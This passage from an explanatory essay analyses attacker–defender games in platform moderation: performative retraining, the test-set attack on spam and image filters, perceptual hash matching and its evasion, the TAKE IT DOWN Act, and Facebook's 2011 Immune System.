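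In equilibrium, the defender picks a threshold at random and flags every pattern whose reward to an attacker exceeds it. With a fixed threshold, attackers would know how far they could safely go. Dritsoula and colleagues proved that the defender loses nothing by considering only rules of this form. With 20 possible patterns, this reduces the options from 1,048,576 classifiers to 21 thresholds.

In this model, attackers keep their reward even when the defender catches them. Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption excludes spam that a filter blocks before anyone reads it. The assumption fits a malicious app that earns money until the app store removes it. Each side also moves only once, and ordinary users never change their habits.

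Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, let the reward depend on detection and allowed for a defender who does not know what a particular attacker wants. The defender's equilibrium strategy in their game also minimises the worst possible loss, which means it would protect the defender equally well even if attackers could observe it and respond. The coin toss in the text-or-links game works the same way. Order of play matters less to a defender who can randomise, as long as attackers learn only the probabilities.

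Most models fix the order of play by assumption. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) review earlier games in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, including some in which the attacker moves first and others in which the defender does. In their own model the defender moves first, because an email filter is already running when spammers start to modify their messages. If the attacker has several equally good replies, they assume it chooses the one that hurts the defender most. On spam and fake reviews, their classifier was more accurate on later data than one from an older model with the same order of play.

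Their reason for choosing that order is sound if the filter stays in place. But spammers know that an email provider can replace its filter next week.

### What retraining converges to

When the data changes, the usual response is to train a new model on recent examples, deploy it and repeat. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) asked where this process ends if each model affects the data used to train the next one. They call such predictions performative. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

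They do not describe anybody's aims or costs. All the reactions go into one mapping, D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Retraining then means

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss on data from D(θₜ)

A model θ is stable if retraining on D(θ), the data that results from deploying it, gives the same model. The best model has the lowest loss on its own D(θ), and it need not be stable. When D(θ) describes people who adapt to a classifier, the best model is the defender's Stackelberg equilibrium, the choice the defender makes by moving first and anticipating how people will respond.

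Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly the data react to the model. If the parameters change by some amount, the data distribution moves by at most ε times that amount. This movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other if both were piles of earth. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. γ is the loss's minimum curvature, so a large γ means the loss rises steeply on either side of its lowest point and the best model is hard to shift.

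Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is one half, ten rounds cut the distance to less than a thousandth of its starting value. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the guarantee no longer holds if any one of the three assumptions fails.

The text-or-links game violates them. When the defender's model relies on text, attackers switch to links. The next model then relies on links, and the attackers switch back. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example with the same pattern, in which the retrained model alternates between 0 and 1 forever. If attackers switch at once, each new model fits the data it was trained on but fails on the data it is applied to, so the defender incurs a loss of 1 every time. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also discusses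 a case with no stable point.

Attackers are likely to break the condition on ε in particular, because they can respond to a small change with a large one. For example, a spammer might send a million copies of one advertisement that scores just below a filter's threshold. If the defender lowers the threshold slightly, the filter will block every copy and the spammer will replace them all, a jump that no finite ε covers. With thousands of spammers and as many different advertisements, the jumps would partly average out, but less so if a few mass campaigns dominate the traffic.

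Attackers' memory is another difficulty for the theory, which requires a given model to produce the same data whenever the defender deploys it. If a platform brought back its filter from three years ago, it would not get the spam of three years ago, because spammers have learned new tricks since.

Most of a platform's data come from people who are not attacking it, and that helps. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) analyses data of which a share α does not react to the model. Only the remaining share can upset the retraining, so the condition becomes

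(1 − α) · ε < γ/β

If the share that reacts is never more than 1 per cent, it can react a hundred times as strongly before the guarantee fails. (A reaction without any limit, like the spammer's jump, still violates it.) The other 99 per cent cause a milder problem, because their habits drift and the stable point moves with them. From one period to the next it moves by at most

β / (γ − β(1 − α)ε) × (α · drift + C · change in α)

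where the drift is the earth mover's distance between the old and new unresponsive data and C is a constant. Retraining then follows a moving target even if attackers do nothing new.

Convergence also does not prove that the model is good. Perdomo and colleagues showed that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every best one, where L limits how quickly the loss can change with the data, so the two are close when ε is small. But in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), John Miller, Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic constructed a problem in which retraining settles on the worst model available. This happens when ε lies between γ/2β and γ/β, which is within the range where convergence is guaranteed. An engineer who saw the parameters settle might wrongly conclude that the model was working well.

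### The faster side follows

All this theory assumes that people fully adapt to one model before the defender trains the next. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) dropped that assumption and let both sides learn over time. They concluded that the order of play depends on how often each side updates. The faster side can settle on its best response between the slower side's moves. The slower side then has to choose with that response in mind, which makes it the leader.

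A defender who updates more slowly than the attackers adapt is called proactive, and one who updates faster is called reactive. Spam filtering illustrates the difference. If a filter stays in place for many months, spammers do best to write whatever gets past that filter. If the provider retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the filter they studied is replaced almost as soon as they act on it. Spammers care about how many people click over the week, which depends mostly on the retrained filter, so they do best to choose emails by how the filter will react to them.

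The text-or-links game gives a rough idea of what speed is worth. Say that attackers take s hours to switch routes after a new filter appears, and the defender takes f hours to retrain after they switch. The defender loses 0.2 for s hours and 1 for the next f hours, and the cycle repeats. The average loss is

(0.2s + f) / (s + f)

If attackers take a week to adapt and the defender takes four hours, the average is 0.22. If attackers take four hours and the defender takes a week, it is 0.98. When both adapt at the same speed, it is 0.6, which is also what it would be if each side chose by tossing a coin.

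Zrnic and colleagues proved a theorem for each order of play. They divide time into epochs, and in each epoch the slower side updates once and the faster side updates many times.

For a proactive defender, the difficulty is that nobody has told it how attackers will respond. It has to experiment. In each epoch it deploys a slightly altered model, waits for the attackers to settle, measures the loss and moves the parameters in the direction that seems to help. Under their assumptions, the defender's average loss over T epochs exceeds the loss at its own Stackelberg equilibrium by at most

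C · √n / T^(1/4)

where n is the number of parameters in the model and C is a constant. The bound shrinks to zero, so the defender ends up doing as well as a leader who knew everything from the start. But it shrinks slowly, since halving it takes sixteen times as many epochs. A filter that stays in place for a month at a time would need sixteen months to halve the bound that it had after the first, and large models have a great many parameters.

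For a reactive defender the result is simpler and has no stated rate. As the epochs become longer and more numerous, the average losses of both sides approach their values at the equilibrium where the attackers lead:

average loss of each side → its loss when attackers lead and the defender gives its best response

The defender can benefit even if the attackers aren't clever. If the defender learns its best response within each epoch, the attackers are the leaders, and their skill affects only how well they do in that role.

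### When both sides prefer the attackers to lead

In a zero-sum game, if the defender does better by following, the attackers do worse. Zrnic and colleagues found that in other games both sides can gain when the defender follows. One of their examples uses linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of a person's features. People want a high prediction and can shift their features by a distance of up to b, while the defender wants an accurate prediction.

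When the defender leads, people take the weights as given and shift their features as far as they can. The defender expects this and gives less weight to the features, which makes its predictions worse for everyone. When the people lead, they know that the more they manipulate, the less weight the defender will give to what they have changed. It pays them to stop at a distance of 1. With b = 2 and the true weights scaled to a length of 1, the figures are:

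| | Defender leads | People lead |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the manipulation | 2 | 1 |
| Defender's extra loss | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| People's average gain in prediction | 0.40 | 0.50 |

If b is 1 or less, the order of play makes no difference. The defender's extra loss here means its loss beyond that caused by unavoidable noise in the outcomes.

Zrnic and colleagues proved a similar result for logistic regression, a standard type of classifier, in a setting where only people in the unfavourable class manipulate their features. Neither side ever does worse when these people lead, and sometimes both do better. In simulations with b = 2, both sides gained when half or nine-tenths of the population were manipulators. When only a tenth were, the order of play made no difference in the long run. Attack shares on large platforms are often even smaller, so a platform should not count on this mutual benefit.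 It may still gain from following, for the simpler reason in the text-or-links game.

The theorems also assume that attackers are "no-regret" learners, meaning that over time their average result becomes as good as if they had stuck to the best single choice. A profitable spam business that measures its clicks might come close to this, but a troll who gives up after three attempts would not. The proof for the reactive case also assumes that attackers change course smoothly when their circumstances change slightly, so it doesn't cover a spammer who replaces a million messages at once.

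In the simulations, the faster side made 100 or 200 updates in each of 50,000 epochs. Such a clear difference in speed may be harder to find in practice. A platform deals with many attackers at once, some of whom change their material within minutes while others use the same template for months. The same filter can then be reactive towards one attacker and proactive towards another, so there is no single leader in the theory's sense. The defender also needs correct labels for new messages quickly, since retraining every two hours achieves little if the labels take two weeks to arrive.

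Zrnic and colleagues treat the attackers' updating speed as fixed and let only the defender choose its own, but they note that attackers might choose theirs too. If both sides want to lead, both have a reason to update more slowly, and each could end up waiting for the other.

Leaders can also exploit a follower's quick response. According to research that Zrnic and colleagues cite, ride-hailing drivers have sometimes agreed to switch off their apps together. The pricing program detected a shortage of drivers and raised fares, and the drivers then returned to earn the higher fares.

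### Learning from attacks already seen

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) identifies conditions under which reacting to attacks is not second best to anticipating them, contrary to the traditional view among security managers. The paper uses "reactive" more loosely than Zrnic and colleagues do, to describe a defender that responds to past attacks but need not be faster than the attacker. In every round of its model, the attacker sees the current defence before choosing where to strike.

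The model is a network of steps that an attacker can take, such as breaking into a web server and moving from there to a database. The defender divides a fixed budget among the steps, and each unit spent on a step makes it more expensive to use. An attacker collects a reward for each place reached. The reactive defender starts without knowing the network or the rewards, and learns of a step only when an attacker uses it. After each attack, it moves some of its budget towards the steps the attacker used, by an amount that depends on the whole history of attacks.

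The comparison is with the best fixed plan, chosen by someone who knows everything about the system. After T rounds, the attacker's average profit against the reactive defender exceeds the profit against that plan by at most this fraction of the defence budget:

√(ln m / 2T) + (ln m + w̄) / T

Here m is the number of steps in the network, and w̄ is the average of 1/w, where a larger w means a step is harder to defend. With 100 steps and every w equal to 1, the bound is about 21 per cent of the budget after 100 rounds and 5 per cent after 1,000.

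Barth and colleagues also measured the attacker's return, meaning total reward divided by total cost. The return against the reactive defender is at most 1 + r times the return against the best fixed plan, provided that

T ≥ [ (13/√2) · (1 + 1/r) · W ]² · ln m

where W is the sum of w over the steps open to an attacker at the start. To come within 10 per cent in a network of 100 steps, with W = 1, the guarantee calls for about 47,000 rounds. Halving r roughly quadruples the number. The defender may do well much sooner, but the theorem does not promise it. Such numbers would be hopeless for a company that suffers three break-ins a year and quite ordinary for an email provider.

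A defender needs to adjust gradually. In the text-or-links game, a defender that always watches the route attackers used last will lose 1 in every round if attackers can see which route it is watching. If the defender can divide its effort, and the loss falls in proportion, shifting a little effort at a time brings it close to an even split and an average loss of 0.6. Barth and colleagues accordingly advise managers not to overreact to the latest attack.

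A reactive defender can also do much better than a planner who lacks information. If a system has n equally exposed targets and the attacker wants only one, a planner who does not know which one has to spread the budget evenly. The attacker's return is then n times what it would be against a fully informed planner. The reactive defender learns which target the attacker wants by watching where the attacks go. Similarly, a software company that knows of five equally serious flaws might put more work into the one that criminals are using.

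These results assume that the defender notices the attacks, that it can shift its resources without penalty, and that no single attack is catastrophic, since a defender cannot learn from an attack it does not survive. Spam on a large network easily meets the last condition because one more advertisement does little harm. Revenge porn does not, at least from the victim's point of view, because the pictures are already out even if the platform can respond better to the next attack. For such material, a defence that anticipates attacks is much better than one that has to see them first.

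### Attackers who plan ahead

A defender who learns from attacks gives attackers a reason to stage decoys. Attackers might fill a network with crude text spam for a week, wait for the retrained filter to focus on text, and then send the links they wanted to send all along. The first week earns them little, but they can recover the cost if the filter then misses the links.

In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) studied attackers willing to make such sacrifices. The defender moves first in each round and tries to infer the attacker's goals from its responses, and the attacker knows how the defender learns. The attacker multiplies the value of a gain by a discount factor ρ, between 0 and 1, for each round it has to wait, so an attacker with a higher ρ looks further ahead. If we treat 1 − ρ as the chance that the attacker leaves after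 any given round, an attacker with ρ = 0.9 expects to stay for about 1/(1 − ρ) = 10 rounds.

Their remedy is to make the defender slower to use what it has learned. Let the defender ignore everything from the most recent k rounds. A misleading move today then cannot affect the defence until about k rounds later. If the attacker can gain at most 1 in any round, everything from that point on is worth at most

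ρᵏ + ρᵏ⁺¹ + ρᵏ⁺² + … = ρᵏ / (1 − ρ)

in today's terms. No attacker would give up more than this amount now in order to mislead the defender. To keep the sacrifice below some small amount η, a delay of

k = (1/(1 − ρ)) · ln( 1 / ((1 − ρ)η) ), rounded up,

is enough. With ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.1 that comes to 47 rounds.

After such a delay the attacker's behaviour is almost honest, in the sense that each move comes within η of the attacker's best immediate reply. The defender can then use a learning method designed for short-sighted attackers, provided that the method tolerates small errors. For a classifier with n features, Haghtalab and colleagues bound the total loss over T rounds, compared with the defender's best fixed choice as leader, by a quantity that grows as

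(1/(1 − ρ))^(1/4) · √n · T^(3/4)

apart from logarithmic factors. An attacker who plans sixteen times as far ahead only doubles this bound, though the defender has to know ρ to choose the right delay. In some other settings they can do without that knowledge by running several copies of the method with different guesses.

The simplest way to build in the delay is to run k copies of a learning method in turn, each using only its own results, but this can multiply the losses by k. Losses are often smaller if the defender works in batches, trying a varied set of defences, collecting all the results and updating once. Many companies already retrain on a schedule, which has a similar effect even if they chose it for convenience. Platforms that postpone bans hide their reaction from the attacker, whereas here the defender delays the update itself.

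This advice conflicts with the case for retraining quickly. Every hour saved in retraining helps against attackers who adapt slowly and think only of the present, but a quick response also makes it worthwhile for others to stage attacks that steer the filter. If one round is a day, the delay in the example would keep a known spam campaign out of the training data for nearly seven weeks, which few platforms would accept.

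A much shorter delay is enough when attackers are less patient. With ρ = 0.5, six rounds achieve the same η. But a platform that closes abusive accounts quickly may still face patient attackers, because an account's lifetime is a poor guide to its owner's patience. A spammer who loses every account within two days and opens new ones the same evening can still plan months ahead.

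## Reusing a single mistake

An attacker who finds one input that gets through does not have to find another. The test set attack has three steps:

1. Submit ordinary inputs, without altering them, and watch the classifier's answers.
2. Stop at the first wrong answer.
3. Submit the same input again for as long as the classifier stays in use.

An attacker can reuse a single mistake because most classifiers stop learning once they are in service and give the same input the same answer every time. Finding and reusing a mistake takes no knowledge of machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues illustrate the search for mistakes with Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. Twitter users posted pictures that had fooled it, including ones of a granola bar and a traffic cone.

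Let r be the classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs and m the number of inputs the attacker can submit. Each new input has a chance r of being a mistake, so the first mistake takes 1/r tries on average. Every later try repeats it. Goodfellow therefore puts the error rate under attack at

(m − 1/r) / m = 1 − 1/(rm)

Goodfellow's example is CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 10,000 test images. If a classifier has r = 0.02 and the attacker gets 10,000 tries, the attacker finds the first mistake after about 50 and reuses it, so the overall error rate is over 99 per cent. Holding the error rate to 5 per cent would require an r of about 0.0001. Goodfellow doubts that this is possible for many tasks, because some inputs are so ambiguous that even the best possible classifier would err more often.

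The real requirement is stricter still. The formula assumes that the first mistake always arrives at the average time, which does no harm when 1/r is much smaller than m but fails when the two are close. At r = 0.0001, an attacker with 10,000 tries has a 63 per cent chance of finding a mistake, and may find it early. Averaging over every possible moment gives

1 − (1 − r)(1 − (1 − r)^m) / (rm)

| Ordinary error rate r | Average tries to first mistake | Error rate under attack, by Goodfellow's formula | Exact average |
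|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0% | 37% |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | below zero | 4.8% |

So r would have to be about 0.00001, ten times lower than Goodfellow's figure, which makes the argument stronger.

For a troll, the relevant error rate r is the share of banned pictures that the filter lets through. This can be far higher than the error rate over all uploads, because most uploads are harmless and easy to classify. For an attacker who needs one particular wrong answer, Goodfellow suggests dividing r by the number of classes. The attack is still feasible with a thousand classes, but a speech recogniser is nearly immune because it can output any sentence.

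### Defences against repetition

The most popular defence against small changes, adversarial training, adds attack images to the training data. It leaves r roughly unchanged or raises it, so the attacker finds a first mistake at least as quickly as before. Certified defences come with a proof that no small change to a given input can alter the answer, but they don't protect against an attacker who submits inputs unaltered. Better training on ordinary data lowers r, but for any r above zero, the error rate under attack still approaches 100 per cent if the classifier stays in use long enough.

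A classifier can also answer at random, with fixed probabilities for each input. A picture that got through once may then fail the next time, so the attacker has to estimate how often each picture succeeds and decide when to stop looking for a better one. But if even one banned picture is more likely to be allowed than blocked, an attacker who finds it can keep reusing it, and randomness can't bring the eventual error rate below about 50 per cent.

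Some classifiers can abstain, which means they give no answer when their confidence is low. This lowers r by turning some mistakes into abstentions, but the effect is as limited as that of any other reduction in r.

None of these defences takes account of how many times an input has already arrived. Goodfellow instead proposes a classifier that stores every input and abstains on repeats. Only new inputs can succeed, each with probability r, so the attacker's success rate cannot exceed r. In the CIFAR-10 example, 10,000 tries would produce at most about 200 mistakes, compared with about 9,950 without the defence. This works only if abstaining blocks the input, as when a spam filter treats a doubtful message as spam.

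This protection also makes the classifier less useful to honest users. Goodfellow gives the example of a legitimate email that goes to two people, each of whom asks the server whether it is spam. The filter abstains on the second request because it is a repeat. On a social network, such a classifier would let one person post a popular cartoon and block everyone who posted it afterwards. Standard test collections don't reveal this problem because they hardly ever contain the same picture twice.

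The defence also fails if the attacker adds a little noise to each copy so that no two are identical. The defender can then reject approximate matches too, but this risks blocking innocent pictures that look similar. Goodfellow does not predict how this contest would end.

An attacker who has a copy of the classifier can bypass the memory by collecting mistakes offline and submitting each one once. At r = 0.02, collecting 10,000 different mistakes means testing about half a million inputs, which a computer can do easily. The error rate is then 100 per cent from the first submission.

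A troll without a copy of the classifier may still be able to practise on a substitute. Goodfellow's 2018 lecture reproduces an experiment by Liu and co-authors, who altered images to fool four models and then tried them on a fifth, which classified at most 6 per cent correctly. Goodfellow hopes that future classifiers will change so unpredictably in use that an attacker's copy soon goes out of date.

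Goodfellow considers the memory defence impractical and offers it only to show that a classifier that changes in use can do what no fixed classifier can. A working defence would probably have to combine several measures, including limits on the number of queries and active learning, in which the system requests the correct label for suspicious inputs. The memory defence lacks this last step, so it can recognise a repeated picture but cannot determine whether the picture breaks the rules.

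### Is a lower error rate a security measure?

Gilmer and colleagues argue that any classifier with errors on its test set is open to the test set attack, so the defences that had increased those errors had made their classifiers easier to attack in this way. They advise that "degrading test error should be assumed to make a system less secure". They also argue that, intuitively, a classifier that errs on a larger share of possible inputs should be easier to attack.

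Goodfellow dissents in a separate subsection of the paper. He argues that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant to security, and that it matters more whether the errors are easy to find, whether they repeat reliably, and whether other models share them. One well-known attack changes every pixel of an image by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss. It produces only one altered image for each original, so the altered images have zero volume in the space of possible images, yet most undefended classifiers get them wrong. According to the 2018 lecture, if two models have the same volume of errors, a defender should prefer the one whose errors are worth less to an attacker or harder to find.

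By 2019, Goodfellow was arguing in an article that lower error rates do not stop attackers from exploiting the same mistake repeatedly, and that researchers need other defences. He describes his co-authors on a joint paper as advocating lower error instead of research on such defences. This is a little unfair, since the joint paper also suggests that bans and user reports might let a site manage with a weak classifier.

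Both sides could cite an earlier result by Gilmer and others, who studied a classifier with an error rate below one in a hundred million on an artificial data set. An attacker could still reliably find errors close to ordinary inputs. The joint paper uses this result to show that even rare errors are dangerous when the attacker is powerful. It also suggests that making errors rarer will not stop such an attacker.

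Goodfellow's formula includes no penalty for a failed attempt and no limit on the number of attempts, m. Under those conditions, Goodfellow is right that no realistic reduction in the error rate, r, will help. But Goodfellow also describes a case where reducing r does help. Intruders try to fool a face recognition system at a guarded entrance by wearing glasses with specially patterned frames. Each failure may lead to arrest, so a low error rate deters them unless they can buy the same system and practise at home.

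### What a failed attempt costs

A platform cannot arrest anyone, but it can close accounts. Suppose, as an illustration, that every attempt the filter catches costs the attacker an account, and that a new account costs c. The attacker makes 1/r tries on average, of which the last succeeds, so finding a mistake costs about

c · (1/r − 1)

At r = 0.02 that is 49 accounts. If each delivered copy is worth v to the attacker, and n copies reach people before the platform removes them, the attack pays only if

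v · n > c · (1/r − 1)

With accounts at one dollar and copies worth one cent each, the attacker has to deliver more than 4,900 copies to make a profit. At a thousand copies an hour, the platform has 4.9 hours to identify the picture and remove it everywhere. Halving r to 0.01 raises the search cost to 99 accounts and gives the platform about twice as long. If accounts cost ten cents, the original 4.9 hours shrink to half an hour.

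Here a lower error rate does improve security, because the attacker needs more attempts to find each mistake. Bans make those attempts costly by forcing the attacker to replace accounts, and fast human labelling limits what the attacker can earn from a mistake. If accounts are free, the search costs nothing and only the speed of removal matters.

The platform can raise the attacker's costs further by closing the accounts that posted the successful copies. If each account posts s copies before the platform closes it, it earns v·s and costs c. At the prices above, an account that posts only 50 copies earns fifty cents and costs a dollar, so the attack loses money even if finding the first mistake costs nothing.

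Strict bans also harm honest users. If a platform bans an account for any flagged post and has a false positive rate of 1 per cent, an ordinary person would lose the account after an average of 100 posts. If it bans accounts after three flagged posts instead, the attacker's 49 failures use up only about 16 accounts. The calculation also assumes that every try has the same chance of success, but attackers who learn from their failures will need fewer accounts.

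### One judgement for every copy

Hash matching supplies the label that the memory defence lacks. A person decides that a picture breaks the rules, and the platform stores a hash, a short code computed from the picture. When a new upload has a matching hash, the platform applies the earlier decision without asking anyone again. The platform stores hashes only for pictures that someone has judged to break the rules, so thousands of people can still post the same harmless cartoon.

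The weakness is the delay before a person has judged the picture. Suppose that D copies get through before the picture joins the list, after which the attacker has to search for a new one. Each cycle then consists of 1/r − 1 failures on average and D successes, so the attacker's success rate is

D / (D + 1/r − 1)

| Copies delivered before listing, D | Success rate at r = 0.02 | Success rate at r = 0.002 |
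|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 51% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 67% |

If D is 1, the platform does as well as the memory defence, and if D has no limit, it faces the full test set attack. Cutting ordinary errors tenfold helps a platform that lists pictures quickly much more than one that lets a thousand copies through before listing a picture.

The table assumes that the platform recognises every copy. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel does, so it finds only identical files. A perceptual hash is a code that stays nearly the same when the picture looks nearly the same. One widely used example is PDQ, which Facebook released to the public in 2019. It works roughly as follows:

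1. Convert the picture to shades of grey and shrink it to a grid of 64 by 64 points.
2. Describe the grid as a sum of wave patterns and keep the strengths of 256 of the broadest ones.
3. Write 1 for each strength above the median and 0 for each one below it.

The result is a string of 256 bits. Two unrelated pictures usually differ in about 128 of them, and Facebook suggested treating pictures as a match if they differ in no more than 31. Resizing a picture or saving it in another format mostly affects fine detail, which the hash leaves out. Heavy cropping changes the broad patterns and can prevent a match.

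Accidental matches appear to be rare. In 2021 Apple tested its own perceptual hash, NeuralHash, by comparing 100 million pictures that did not show child sexual abuse with a list of known abuse images from the American non-profit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). It reported three false matches. At that rate, a platform with a billion uploads a day would get 30 false matches daily. If one upload in a million were on the list and the system found them all, there would also be 1,000 correct matches a day, so about 97 per cent of all matches would be correct. The rate of false matches would differ with another list, another hash or a looser threshold for counting two images as a match.

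Deliberate evasion is much easier. In 2022 Shubham Jain, Ana-Maria Crețu and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye showed that attacks on several perceptual hashes, including PDQ, could alter more than 99.9 per cent of pictures enough to avoid a match while keeping the content recognisable. A looser matching threshold would catch more altered copies but would also flag enormous numbers of innocent pictures. Hash matching therefore works best against people who pass on a picture unchanged.

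Platforms also share hashes, so one judgement can apply on many sites. In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared list of hashes of terrorist material. NCMEC runs Take It Down for sexual images of people under 18, and the British charity SWGfL runs StopNCII.org for adults whose intimate pictures others have shared or threatened to share. Someone who uses StopNCII.org computes the hash on their own device and submits only that. The picture stays private, but the charity cannot check what it shows, so a wrong entry may go unnoticed until a platform finds a match and looks at the picture.

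### When the label is wrong

Image matching applies a mistaken label as efficiently as a correct one. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews content decisions by Facebook's owner Meta, described such a case in 2022. Sixteen months after a user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating someone, Facebook removed it because it matched an image that a reviewer had mistakenly added to a bank of banned images. 215 people appealed against removals of the cartoon and 98 per cent of them won, but Meta took the image out of the bank only when the case reached the Board.

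Suppose reviewers wrongly reject 2 per cent of harmless pictures. If they judge 1,000 posts of one cartoon independently, they will remove about 20. With hash matching, there is a 98 per cent chance that all 1,000 stay up and a 2 per cent chance that all 1,000 come down. The average number of removals is the same, but the mistakes are concentrated on one picture and everyone who shares it. A shared hash list can extend the mistake to other platforms.

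Central storage also makes the mistake easier to correct, since deleting one entry stops all further removals based on it. But someone must first connect the appeals with the entry. The Board recommended that Meta reassess images in its banks when many people appeal and many of those appeals succeed.

### The Take It Down Act

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) legally requires platforms to try to remove copies of some reported images. It covers intimate pictures and videos, including realistic fakes, published without the consent of the person shown. That person, or someone authorised to act for them, must send the platform a signed request with contact details, enough information to locate the picture or video, and a statement of good-faith belief that it was published without consent. Within 48 hours, the platform must remove it and make "reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known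 identical copies".

This spares victims from having to find and report every copy, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) points out in its business guidance. But the duty covers fewer copies than perceptual hashing can detect. On an ordinary reading, a cropped or mirrored picture is not an identical copy, so the victim may have to send another request and wait up to another 48 hours. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, lists the duty to look for copies among the points still uncertain. The FTC recommends that platforms consider using hashing to keep removed pictures from reappearing, and sharing the hashes with NCMEC and StopNCII.org.

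The 48 hours also begin only when the platform receives a valid request. Copies may have circulated for weeks by then.

The Act puts much more pressure on platforms to remove pictures than to keep them up. A platform that fails to comply can face a penalty of $53,088 per violation. If it removes a picture in good faith because the circumstances make unlawful publication apparent, it is not liable, even when the picture turns out to be lawful. Even if a platform thought a request had only a 1 per cent chance of being valid, refusing it would have an expected cost of about $531, assuming that refusing a valid request always brought the full penalty. The removal procedure gives the person who posted the picture no opportunity to object.

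*A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that the Act's removal system may reach more content than its criminal ban. The Act's text supports this reading. To convict someone of publishing a picture of an adult, prosecutors must show, among other things, that the picture is not a matter of public concern and that publishing it caused harm or was meant to. A removal request need not address either point. A mistaken or dishonest request can therefore get a lawful picture removed, and because platforms must also look for copies, the same mistake can affect other people's posts.

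Enforcement of the removal rules began on 19 May 2026, when the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints. The agency's chairman had written to fifteen companies the week before, including Alphabet, Meta, TikTok and X. The FTC's *TIDA Stakeholder Letter* set out the same duties and hashing advice as the guidance. The agency also sent warnings to twelve "nudify" sites, which produce fake nude pictures of real people, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). In the FTC template for these warnings, staff state that they have "reason to believe" the site is breaking the law.

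In September the FTC was still asking for reports of platforms that had missed the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). Such complaints can reveal pictures that stayed up too long, but not how many lawful pictures platforms removed by mistake.

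## The cycle of attack, detection and response on large platforms

A banned picture does most of its harm between the first copy that gets through and the moment the platform can recognise the rest. The same is true of phishing messages and fake accounts. Stein, Chen and Mangla (2011), in *Facebook Immune System*, described how Facebook tried to shorten that interval. They divided the contest into four phases:

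| Phase | Who controls it | What ends it | How the defender can change its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attacker | The platform detects the attack | Shorten it with user reports and programs that look for unusual activity |
| Detect | Attacker | The platform responds | Shorten it by building and deploying classifiers faster |
| Defense | Defender | The attacker notices the response | Lengthen it by hiding the response |
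| Mutate | Defender | The attacker launches a changed attack | Lengthen it by relying on features that are expensive to change |

During Detect, the platform knows about the attack but is still training a model or collecting the web addresses involved, so the attack continues. During Mutate, the attacker prepares a new attack, and the platform is in control only in the sense that the old one no longer works. If the harmless phases are long enough and the harmful ones short enough, attacking stops being profitable.

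One of their examples goes through the cycle almost twice. Phishers used stolen accounts to send hundreds of friends a message with a predictable subject line, and Facebook filtered the text. The phishers then broke up the words with punctuation, HTML tags and images, and spread the messages over different parts of the site. Facebook responded by using spam reports, signs of the disguise itself and the senders' internet addresses to detect the messages. To get around the address checks, the phishers had to send their messages through networks of hijacked computers, which cost far more than adding punctuation.

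### Facebook's defences in 2011

In March 2011 the system was checking 25 billion actions a day, with peaks of 650,000 a second. When a user had to wait for the result, the check took less than 50 milliseconds. To work that fast, a classifier needs most of its information ready in advance, and three feedback loops supplied it:

- Simple counters, such as the number of times a web address had appeared in the past hour, were up to date within 10 to 15 milliseconds.
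- Programs that read the activity logs produced more complicated features within 5 to 10 seconds.
- A data warehouse processed each day's activity in bulk. It could count how many different people had posted an address, but the answer might be a day old.

The quick counters help shorten the Attack phase. The slower features use more data, so they are harder for attackers to manipulate, which lengthens the Mutate phase.

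The engineers also removed a delay in their own process. Adding a feature had meant writing and testing new code and sending it to thousands of machines, so they designed a small programming language that let analysts define a feature or rule and load it while the system was running.

The paper's timing evidence comes from a single phishing campaign. It began with a few accounts, and each stolen account then sent more messages. Facebook detected the campaign in its eighth hour, and the volume fell as the owners got their accounts back. The engineers chose this example themselves and report no average times or comparison with an earlier system.

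### Speed and accuracy

Stein and colleagues argue that a fast response can matter more than an accurate one. If an attack affects 1,000 users today, a response with a 2 per cent false positive rate harms 20 people. Waiting until tomorrow to reduce the rate to 1 per cent harms 1,000 people if the attack affects 100,000 users by then.

An attack that grows a hundredfold in a day doubles about every 3.6 hours. Waiting for a better classifier that halves the error rate therefore reduces the number of mistakes only if the classifier is ready within 3.6 hours. Even then, the attack spreads during the wait.

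The argument assumes that the number of mistakes grows with the size of the attack. This is reasonable if the platform checks only accounts the attack has affected, for instance by locking every account that sent a certain link. But a filter that checks everyone's messages makes most of its mistakes on people who have nothing to do with the attack. If it checks ten million harmless messages a day, a false-positive rate of 2 per cent blocks 200,000 of them, however small the attack is. A platform therefore needs to limit a crude response to a narrow group of accounts or messages. It can also use a crude classifier at first and replace it soon afterwards, as Facebook's system allowed.

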